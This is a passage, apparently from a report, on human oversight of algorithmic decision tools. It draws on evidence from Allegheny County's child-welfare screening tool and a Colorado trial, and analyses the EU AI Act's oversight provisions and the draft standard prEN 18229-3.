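An overseer correcting unfair outputs needs to know what counts as unfair. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that if a larger share of one group than of another would repay a loan, a score generally cannot be equally well calibrated for both groups and also have equal error rates, unless it predicts perfectly. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

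*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the related question of whether an overseer at the company using a hiring system must accept the provider's interpretation of fairness. The company should settle this before the overseer reviews any files. For the biased AI in the experiment, the rule could have been as simple as ignoring the grades for gender and nationality.

Even a clear rule doesn't show an overseer patterns across cases. If someone picked women over comparable men 54% of the time, as the professionals without AI did, it would take about 600 choices to distinguish that split from chance, and each professional made only 12. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026) notes that discriminatory patterns are often easier to detect and correct in algorithms than in human practice. Employers can make human decisions easier to check by recording each recommendation with the final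 choice and comparing both across groups. This requires data on gender or ethnicity, which some employers do not hold and which need careful protection.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that overseers document and explain their overrides, and that someone review these for bias. Having to explain overrides could discourage overseers from making them. Clerks in the Polish job centres had to justify every change and made very few. Reviewers would also need to check cases where overseers agreed with the AI, because an overseer who accepts a biased recommendation passes on its discrimination.

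Recruiters have little reason to reopen the file of a woman the system ranked low if their company judges them by how quickly they fill posts. The company could count well-founded corrections as good work and give recruiters time to make them. A repeat of the European experiment could test this by having an employer tell some professionals to disregard gender and nationality, and paying others for correcting biased recommendations. If the professionals still gave the biased recommendations as much weight as before, the employer should fix or withdraw the system, because human oversight would not make it fair.

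## Child-welfare call screening in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. They hear the caller's account, can read the family's records and may disagree with a computer-generated risk score. The professionals in the European experiment, by contrast, saw only six facts about each applicant, and nobody had asked them to correct the AI. Two studies suggest that the screeners' discretion protected families from some of the tool's errors and part of its racial imbalance. These studies are some of the best evidence that overseers can help, although both results need qualification.

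### From the phone call to the score

Allegheny County must investigate every report that meets the state's legal definition of child abuse. Its Department of Human Services may investigate or dismiss other reports, which mostly allege neglect (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score for these other reports. The county was the first to use such a tool. By 2021, 26 states had considered predictive analytics, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

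The screener takes the call, looks up the family in the county's databases, makes a recommendation and then runs the tool. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom built the tool, explain that it estimates the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. The tool uses birth records and records of earlier reports, court cases, jail stays and contacts with other county services, but not race. It converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, or in some cases a notice instead of a number.

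| Result | What the screener sees | How to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | A high-risk notice; the default is to investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve dismissing the report |
| Score of 12 or less, with no child aged 6 or under | A low-risk notice; the default is to dismiss | No special approval needed |
| Anything else | The number | There is no default |

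A supervisor makes the final decision in every case. If the county "screens in" a report, an investigator visits the home and talks to people such as teachers and relatives. The investigator must finish within 60 days. The county may then close the matter, offer or require services, monitor the family, or ask a court to remove the child. Between 2010 and 2019, the county screened in 44% of discretionary reports, and about 9% of those led to a removal within three months. Investigators do not see the score, so they can judge the family without its influence.

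### When the scores were wrong

For about the first year and a half, a technical fault distorted some scores. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could miss parts of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores screeners had seen with recalculated ones, using 11,802 reports, and found that most of the original scores were correct or close.

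Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. When it displayed a notice to investigate, they sent 66% of cases for investigation overall, but only 57% when the notice was mistaken. They therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken notices, but they also rejected many correct ones (about 33%, assuming one notice in ten was mistaken).

Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for services for more than half of the underestimated calls, but only 15% of the others. Investigators did not see the score, so their decisions support the screeners' judgement.

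It is less clear that the screeners knew the score was wrong. The fault affected the calculation, but the correct records were still in the database, so a screener who read them and gave the score little weight would have made the same decisions as one who noticed the error. The outcome for the family is the same either way, but the fault is harder to find if screeners don't notice the error. Correcting individual cases did not quickly reveal the miscalculation, which is why Gaube and colleagues assign the search for patterns to a separate role.

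The screeners paid some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they still investigated around 45% of reports overall, but the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among families whose recalculated score called for the notice.

### The racial gap with and without workers

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone, assuming that every case with a score of at least 15 would be investigated. The county then sent them better data, and they published corrected results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table uses the corrected data and includes two other cut-offs calculated from the published counts.

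| Decision rule | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, score of 10 or more | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 |
| Tool alone, score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, high-risk notice only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The workers' decisions had a smaller gap than any of these automatic rules. But the main comparison somewhat exaggerates the workers' effect, because the rule with a cut-off of 15 would have investigated 58% of all children, many more than the workers did. The county also never intended to let the tool decide alone. The gap hardly changed compared with the workers' earlier decisions.

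The researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021 to learn how they used the tool. Most said it gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services. One screener pointed out that families with private insurance see private therapists, whose records the county does not have. Another wanted to dismiss a report with a score of 20 because there was little point in investigating the home when the child was already in custody. A third recommended investigating a family with a score of only 11 because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and dental problems.

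Several workers considered that people might report Black families more readily, but most did not set out to reduce the racial gap. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". GroupLens' plain-language summary *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who thought a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

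These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers had shown the workers the racial figures before asking about them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), based on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, gives another reason for caution. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in between. When a score conflicted with their decision, they rarely changed the decision. Instead, they said that the algorithm overemphasised history and lacked context, which may be true but also gives them an easy reason never to reconsider.

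Rittenhouse and colleagues give the tool more credit. They compared reports before and after its introduction and estimate that it reduced the racial gap in screening by about 3 percentage points, from an initial 11. The gap fell most, by 6 points, among families with scores of 18 to 20. In most of these cases the default was to investigate, so limiting discretion seems to have produced much of the reduction. Their method assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, and the tool's builders have an interest in a good result, but the pattern makes sense.

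It also doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues. Under the tool alone, Black families would have been investigated much more often than white families because more Black families had high scores. But among families with the same score, workers had also investigated Black families more often. A default pushes both groups towards the same investigation rate at a given score, so it can narrow the gap in human decisions even if the scores themselves are more unequal.

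### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. None of the studies discussed above could randomize access to the score. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and they could see the scores for a random selection of households.

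The teams did not have to consult the score, though they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Their training included examples in which following the score would be wrong, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history. The score summarised records the workers could already look up, but it did not take the new allegation into account.

Grimon and Mills measured the results in hospital records, which do not depend on what the child protection agency decides.

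| Outcome for children whose teams could see the score | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | 21% lower | 0.068 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 16% lower | 0.585 |

The fall in injuries amounts to about 34 fewer admissions per 1,000 children, a large effect for a tool that only displays a number. The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level and the researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them.

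The teams chose to investigate more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm, although they carried out no more investigations than before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. A high score was not always a reason for another visit, since the county had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year.

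The results on inequality are weaker. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by roughly 50% to 80%, but chance could explain this. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result because of an error in the statistical software command. When teams couldn't see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This difference almost disappeared when teams could see the score, but only 170 children in the trial were Black.

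Grimon and Mills conclude that workers using the tool probably did better than the tool would have alone. Their trial did not test this directly, because it randomized only whether workers saw the score, and workers made every decision. Letting the tool decide alone would have been illegal and impractical, so the researchers estimated what would have happened. The trial's evidence that workers improved on the score is therefore weaker than its evidence that the score helped them.

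### What the critics object to

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published an analysis of the Allegheny tool. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the analysis found that the tool caused a larger share of Black families to be screened in and rated households as riskier when a disabled person lived there. The concern about disability is understandable because the first version of the tool used public behavioural health records, which could include a visit to a public clinic but not a wealthier family's private treatment. Leaving out race does not prevent unequal scores, because reports about Black children tend to involve more children and the tool displays the highest score in the household, which can raise a larger family's result but never lower it.

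A more basic objection is that comparing decisions does not show which were right. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child was later removed or reported again. But removal depends partly on the county, because, as one worker said, "we're the only ones that can remove the children." If the county dismisses a report and nobody notices the harm that follows, the dismissal counts as correct. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it; in the corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

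A smaller racial gap could mean fewer needless investigations or more missed children. Rittenhouse and colleagues try to separate the two. After the tool's introduction, about 20% of reports involving Black children led to an investigation that confirmed no allegation, compared with 18% for white children. In another 2.7% of reports involving Black children and 1.2% of those involving white children, the county dismissed the report but a child entered foster care within six months. Both kinds of error were less common than before the tool, but they still affected Black children more. Foster care is an imperfect measure of harm, so these figures are not conclusive, but they show why the gap in screening rates alone is a poor target.

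The county replies that the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it. It also cites outside evaluations and a pre-launch ethics review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it improved accuracy. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) had more mixed results. Cheng and colleagues summarise it as finding that accuracy improved for children screened in but may have worsened slightly for those screened out.

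The county still uses the tool, according to its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is misleading because the model predicts court-ordered removal. Some children suffer harm without being removed, and workers told Cheng and colleagues that courts sometimes place children outside the home for other reasons, such as a conflict with a parent.

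### Why discretion helped

Four conditions probably helped the screeners, though no study varied them one at a time.

- **Independent information.** Screeners had the caller's account, which the workers said the score did not properly reflect, and the original records. This protected families from a faulty calculation. It would give less protection if the records themselves were wrong or one-sided.
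- **Training.** The screeners in the study of wrong scores had learned to judge families before the tool existed. Anyone hired since August 2016 has not worked without it there. The county could withhold the score in a random sample of cases to check whether newer staff can still judge well on their own.
- **Time.** De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers had time to inspect the records, but give no figure. A screener with no time to open the file would have had little besides the call to set against the score.
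- **Permission to differ.** Supervisors dismissed 21% of the cases with a high-risk notice in the data that Cheng and colleagues first used, although they had to document their reasons. Polish job-centre clerks also had to justify changes, but made very few. A written justification therefore need not suppress disagreement where a supervisor reviews every case anyway and managers accept that the tool can be wrong.

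These conditions gave the screeners considerable autonomy, but supervisors make the final decision, which is why one screener said, "I have very limited power". The conditions also let screeners treat individual cases fairly, as with the child who was already in custody. Fairness between groups improved on some measures but remains incomplete.

Accountability is better than in most of the other cases. A named supervisor decides, and the county disclosed the fault and gave outside researchers its data even when their findings might embarrass it. But this mainly makes the county answerable to researchers and the public. Before the tool, screeners almost never learned what happened to the families they had judged, except after a death or near-death. Staff cannot easily learn from their mistakes or answer for them without such feedback.

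Parents are in a much weaker position. The screening process that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe has no step at which parents learn the score, see the records behind it or contest the decision to investigate. They can give their side to the investigator, but the investigator doesn't know the score and so cannot discuss it. There are good reasons not to warn a possibly violent parent before a visit, but these no longer apply once an investigation has closed without finding danger. The county could then tell the family which records raised the score and correct any mistakes, so that the same mistakes don't raise it again the next time someone calls.

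## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the draft standard for human oversight

Allegheny County chose to give its screeners records, training and permission to disagree with the risk score. The EU's AI Act will oblige organisations that use high-risk systems to provide some of the same things. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to appoint competent overseers. But neither article requires anyone to show that the overseers catch errors. A draft technical standard may partly fill that gap.

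### What the provider must make possible

Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore a backup for a system that should already be reasonably safe.

Article 14 allows oversight measures that the provider builds into the system, measures that the provider specifies for the user to carry out, or both, provided they suit the risks, the context and how independently the system operates. For software that ranks job applicants, the provider could build in a warning that a CV is unlike those the model learned from. It could also specify that the employer have a second recruiter recheck some refusals each week. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of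 artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes this as a shared responsibility, in which the developer makes oversight possible and the user carries it out.

The provider must supply the software in a form that enables the recruiter to do five things:

- Understand what the software can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies. It may, for example, handle career breaks badly.
- Stay aware of automation bias.
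- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80% chance of doing well in the job, or merely that the applicant ranks above 80% of the others.
- Decide not to use the software in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Stop the software, through a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These are abilities, so a provider can comply even if the recruiter never uses them. They are also required only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives the provider some discretion. Awareness of automation bias is probably the least useful of the five. The professionals in the European hiring experiment could see exactly how the AI was biased, yet they followed its recommendations as often as other professionals followed those of the fair AI.

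Laux reports that the European Parliament wanted to add that people should not interfere with a system if this would increase the risks or make it perform worse. The final article has no such limit. The proposal had some merit, since an overseer can spoil correct outputs, but someone looking at a doubtful output usually can't tell in advance whether intervening will make things worse.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a railway station with a watchlist. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose the system wrongly matches 100 passers-by, and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of such matches. One checker would let 20 false matches through, while two who judge independently would let through 4. However, requiring two confirmations also lets more wanted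 people escape. If each checker recognises 90% of the correct matches, both will confirm only 81%. That seems a reasonable trade where a mistake can lead to an innocent person's arrest.

However, EU or national lawmakers may waive the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception could therefore remove the safeguard where a false match can do the most damage.

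A company cannot escape Article 14 by having a person approve every output. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. As Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) points out, the guidelines make no exception for systems with a human in the loop. The AI Act therefore avoids a weakness of the GDPR's Article 22, which gave Uber a reason to claim that its employees had taken part in decisions.

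### What the organisation using the system must do

Much of what went wrong in the Polish job centres and at Cigna happened inside the organisation using the system (the deployer), so Article 26 matters at least as much as Article 14. It requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. For the uses listed in Annex III, deployers must also tell people that the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

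"Support" could be the most important word here because it might cover enough time per case, but the Act doesn't define it and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The Act doesn't limit caseloads or how long someone may watch a screen, and it doesn't stop managers from setting targets that discourage overrides. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the lack of provisions on organisation and on the duration of oversight. A general law can hardly prescribe minutes per case for both radiologists and recruiters, but the Act could have protected overseers from punishment for disagreeing with the system, as the Platform Work Directive does for people who oversee platforms.

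Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. These are public bodies, private organisations providing public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. The assessment must cover who might suffer harm, how oversight will work and how people can complain. An ordinary private employer that buys CV-ranking software does not have to do one. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published in November 2026, invites comments on a standard questionnaire until 15 January 2027.

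### What the affected person can demand

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

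An employer might have to tell a rejected applicant that the software ranked her 140th out of 200 and that the recruiter read only the first 50 files. She would then know that no human had considered her application, which a list of the factors behind her score would not show.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not cover critical infrastructure or systems that are high-risk only because they form part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices. A woman whose radiologist uses AI to read her mammogram may therefore have no such right. The article also doesn't require the employer to reconsider a decision after explaining it. The applicant can complain to an authority under Article 85 that someone has broken the Act, but she would need to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination, to have her application reopened.

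### How the provisions match the four criteria

| Provision | Criterion it mainly serves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14: understanding and interpreting the system | Transparency for the overseer | Any requirement that the information help to identify a particular wrong output |
| Article 14: overriding and stopping the system | Autonomy of the overseer | Protection from managers who penalise overrides |
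| Article 14: two-person check | Fairness of the procedure | Guaranteed application in policing and border control |
| Article 26: competent overseers with authority and support | Autonomy of the overseer | Rules on caseloads, shifts and targets |
| Article 26: monitoring and logs | Accountability, and transparency for auditors | A duty to measure how many errors overseers catch |
| Article 27: fundamental rights assessment | Fairness | Coverage of most private employers |
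| Article 86: explanation | Transparency and autonomy for the affected person | A right to have the decision reconsidered |

Fairness between groups gets the least attention. Corrêa and colleagues count only five mentions of fairness in the Act's 144 pages and find no definition in its binding part. The preamble describes fairness in terms such as equal access and the absence of discriminatory effects. Article 14 covers discrimination indirectly, because equal treatment is a fundamental right, but none of the five abilities involves comparing groups. A recruiter who sees one file at a time may correct more mistakes about men than about women without noticing.

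The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, exceptionally allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This removes a legal obstacle for employers that want to check their recruiters' decisions for bias, but does not require employers to do so.

The Act makes companies more accountable to regulators than to the people affected. A company that breaches its duties under Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms. Because the company pays the fine, it is harder to leave all the blame with an individual overseer. But as Corrêa and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't directly regulate liability, so anyone seeking compensation has to rely on other laws.

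### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties mainly because the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

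| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 26 and 27 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers to bring older high-risk systems meant for public authorities into line |

The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before then.

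Older systems could remain exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, unless the system is meant for public authorities. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company could sell one copy of its CV-ranking software in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 14. Frequent updates will probably bring many AI products under the Act, but the exemption gives providers a reason to avoid major changes, including those that would make a system easier to oversee.

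The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Organisations now have to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that this knowledge is sufficient. Article 26 sets a stricter requirement, but only for appointed overseers.

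In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time, leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. For human oversight, though, the demands seem more vague than excessive. Neither providers nor regulators can easily tell what would satisfy Article 14.

Official guidance should help, but the Commission started with guidance on which systems are high-risk. It opened that draft for comments until 23 June 2026, and guidance on how to comply was to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* records that the Commission had planned to develop guidelines during 2026 on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties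 of providers and deployers.

### The draft standard prEN 18229-3

Companies will probably pay more attention to the technical standard. Once the EU publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Providers may comply in another way, but then have to demonstrate compliance themselves. The presumption applies to the system, so it does not show that an employer has appointed a competent recruiter with enough time to oversee it.

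The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

The draft standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's page on the draft, gives 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. DIN sells the text from €105.20 and publishes the contents list for free. The list shows which topics the draft covers but not how strict its rules are.

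One clause deals with the "reaction timeframe". An overseer can prevent harm in real time only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the system to respond < time until harm

In Tempe, the car's alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to brake. A provider that compares warning time with human reaction time before selling a system can see whether the human safeguard is physically possible.

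The draft standard has a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". For a suspended Uber driver, a prompt review afterwards may be acceptable because the company can restore the account and pay for lost work. For a car, the remedy has to be automatic braking, a lower speed or a decision not to drive on that road. The clause would do harm if providers could declare intervention infeasible and promise to study the logs later. A separate clause on "limitations on residual risk" may restrict how much danger providers can leave to the deployer.

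The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories. The examples and weaknesses in the table are illustrations.

| Category | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A senior recruiter rechecks a sample of last week's refusals | The harm may already be irreversible |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Software warns a nurse that a dose is unusually high | The overseer misses any error that triggers no alert |
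| Continuous monitoring | An operator watches a self-driving car throughout a trip | Attention fades, especially if the system rarely fails |

None of the three headings mentions a person who must approve every output, which fits Baum and Laux's view that such approval alone is not oversight. Alerts are useful only if the system can detect when it is likely to fail. A hospital might therefore combine alerts with retrospective review, which can reveal errors that triggered no alert.

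The draft also separates four ways to intervene. If a recruiter disregards a low score, they judge the applicant without it. If they override it, they replace the result, and later steps in the process have to use the new one. Reversing it means undoing a result that has already taken effect, for instance by withdrawing a rejection letter. The fourth is moving the system to a safe state, which for the hiring software could mean holding all rejections until someone has investigated. Switching a system off does not always make it safe, for example when a car is moving on a motorway.

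Testing these functions separately would be worthwhile because a system can offer one and lack another. For example, the university admissions officer with the pseudo-option could disregard the software's ranking but not override it.

The draft's most promising heading is "Testing for automation bias", which it lists separately from awareness of the bias. The final standard will go further than the wording of Article 14 if it requires experiments with realistic overseers, but the clause will add very little if a provider can pass by asking people whether they know about automation bias.

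### Checklists and experiments

What Article 14 achieves will depend largely on how strictly oversight is tested. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, suggest that a checklist might include, for example, whether the overseer has received adequate training. An auditor can check such items quickly and compare the results between companies.

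Cigna's process might well have passed a checklist. Its medical directors were qualified doctors, had authority to approve a claim and could, in principle, open the file. To catch the problem, the checklist would have needed an item on whether they did open it, and another after the next scandal. Langer and colleagues note that the list of possible requirements could grow indefinitely. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its choice was the best possible.

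The alternative is to observe overseers at work and count how often they detect errors and intervene correctly. This is expensive and requires people who know how to design experiments. Results from one setting may not apply in another, since a person supervising a car needs sustained attention and a person supervising a hiring tool needs to think about fairness. Small companies would struggle most. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt. It might be better to base the decision to run an experiment on the stakes, because a checklist can leave no doubt and still be wrong.

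### A test with planted errors

To test the recruiters who oversee its ranking software, an employer could first have a panel of experienced recruiters assess 240 past applications without seeing the software's output and agree on who deserved an interview. Twenty other recruiters would then review the same applications with the software's recommendations. The testers would make 12 recommendations wrong for each recruiter, choosing different applications each time so that the result doesn't depend on 12 unusual cases. The recruiters would know that tests take place but not which recommendations are wrong, and they would work at their normal speed. At three minutes per application, the twenty recruiters' reviews would take 240 hours of staff time in total.

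The test would measure the share of errors recruiters catch (*d* in the Polish case) and the share of correct recommendations they wrongly override (*f*). Another group could review the applications without recommendations. If recruiters judge an application less accurately with a wrong recommendation than with none, the difference directly measures automation bias. The testers should also follow each correction through the system to check that it changes the result.

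Suppose recruiters catch 60% of the errors and spoil 2% of the correct recommendations. The middle column shows the test of 4,800 reviews, and the right-hand column applies the same two rates to a better system.

| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 240 | 48 |
| Errors caught | 144 | 29 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 91 | 95 |
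| Errors left after oversight | 187 | 114 |

With the weaker system, oversight removes 53 errors. With the better one, it more than doubles them. In general, oversight reduces errors only if the system's own error rate *e* is high enough:

e > f ÷ (d + f)

Here the threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.62, or about 3.2%. Recruiters might interfere less as the software improves, which would lower *f*, and catching one serious error may matter more than spoiling a few recommendations. Still, a useful overseer can become harmful after an update. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat such tests, but this calculation is a reason to repeat them whenever the system's error rate changes substantially.

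The test would measure fairness less precisely. With 240 planted errors, the margin of error around a catch rate of 60% is about 6 percentage points. If half the errors concern women and half concern men, the margin for the difference between the two groups is about 12 points, and variation between recruiters would widen both margins. An employer would need a larger test to detect a modest bias. The panel's judgement is also open to dispute, since experienced recruiters may share the prejudice the test is meant to find.

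People may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Airports reduce this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and telling screeners afterwards. An employer could similarly plant errors among live applications, as long as it removed them all before they affected anyone.

### Three layers of oversight

A recruiter who passes this test may still miss a pattern that appears only across thousands of applications. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. They separate all three from the task itself, which may already involve people using the AI.

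One example is a hospital tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report before it causes harm. In the systemic layer, a developer monitors results across many patients and retrains the model if its accuracy declines. In the compliance layer, an officer checks whether the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties, and can order retraining based on patient reports. The hospital has to give each person a defined task, enough time and a way to pass on what they find.

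In Allegheny County, someone in the systemic layer who regularly compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones would have been more likely than the screeners to find the technical fault.

Article 14 is mainly about the real-time layer. The Act covers parts of the other two through the deployer's duty to monitor, the provider's duty to follow its system after sale, and inspections by national authorities. It also connects the layers to some extent by requiring deployers to pass on relevant monitoring findings to the provider and report risks and serious incidents. This works for minor errors only if the deployer collects its recruiters' corrections and recognises that a repeated one is relevant. Extra layers may also lead each person to assume that somebody else will catch the error. The framework reduces this risk by assigning tasks explicitly, but it is a proposal, and how much each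 layer reduces harm will vary between settings.

### Green's objection and institutionalised distrust

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green says people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, yet the promise of a human overseer reassures officials and the public, so governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

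Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works before adopting one. The public would then have a chance to review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Some evidence supports the claim about reassurance. Laux cites research by Naomi Aoki, which found that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. If the human's checks achieve nothing, that trust is misplaced. But the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. Screeners in Allegheny County seem to have protected some families from wrong scores, and Swedish radiologists rejected many false warnings. Oversight sometimes works, which weakens Green's pessimism. But nobody can tell from the job description whether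 it will work, so the case for asking for evidence is stronger.

By design, the AI Act does not rely on human oversight alone. A provider must also manage risks, use suitable data and achieve adequate accuracy, so having a human overseer does not excuse selling a faulty system. In practice, a buyer may still treat the overseer as a reason not to ask how often the system is wrong.

Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may trust the system too much or lack time and knowledge, but they consider the extra safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. Their conclusion holds only if overseers prevent more harm than they cause, and the planted-error example shows that they may not. It also assumes that nobody neglects other safeguards because a human is present, as Uber did when it relied on an attentive operator.

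A stronger reply is that demanding proof before every change can keep people in a worse system for longer if the existing human decisions are bad. A hospital should not need a trial with 100,000 women for every software update, and Green's demand does not have to mean that. An employer could run the test with 20 recruiters in a few weeks, and regulators could reserve larger studies for systems that might kill people or deprive them of their livelihood. Democratic approval makes sense for a welfare agency, but review by a regulator would be more realistic for a private employer.

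Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and asks how institutions can allow for this. They may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, whether they influence the original decision or check it later, for example by reading system logs. Laux borrows a solution from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because democratic institutions assume that officials may fail or abuse their power. "Institutionalised distrust" applies the same thinking to overseers, through six principles. A welfare office might apply them like this:

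- **Justification:** it explains why a person should oversee these decisions and what they should achieve.
- **Periodical mandates:** it appoints overseers for a limited time and reviews their work before renewing the appointment.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide the most serious cases.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** the team that checks decisions does not also set the targets for cutting benefits.
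- **Justiciability and accountability:** claimants can challenge an overseer's decision before a court.
- **Transparency:** it publishes how often overseers intervene and how often they are right.

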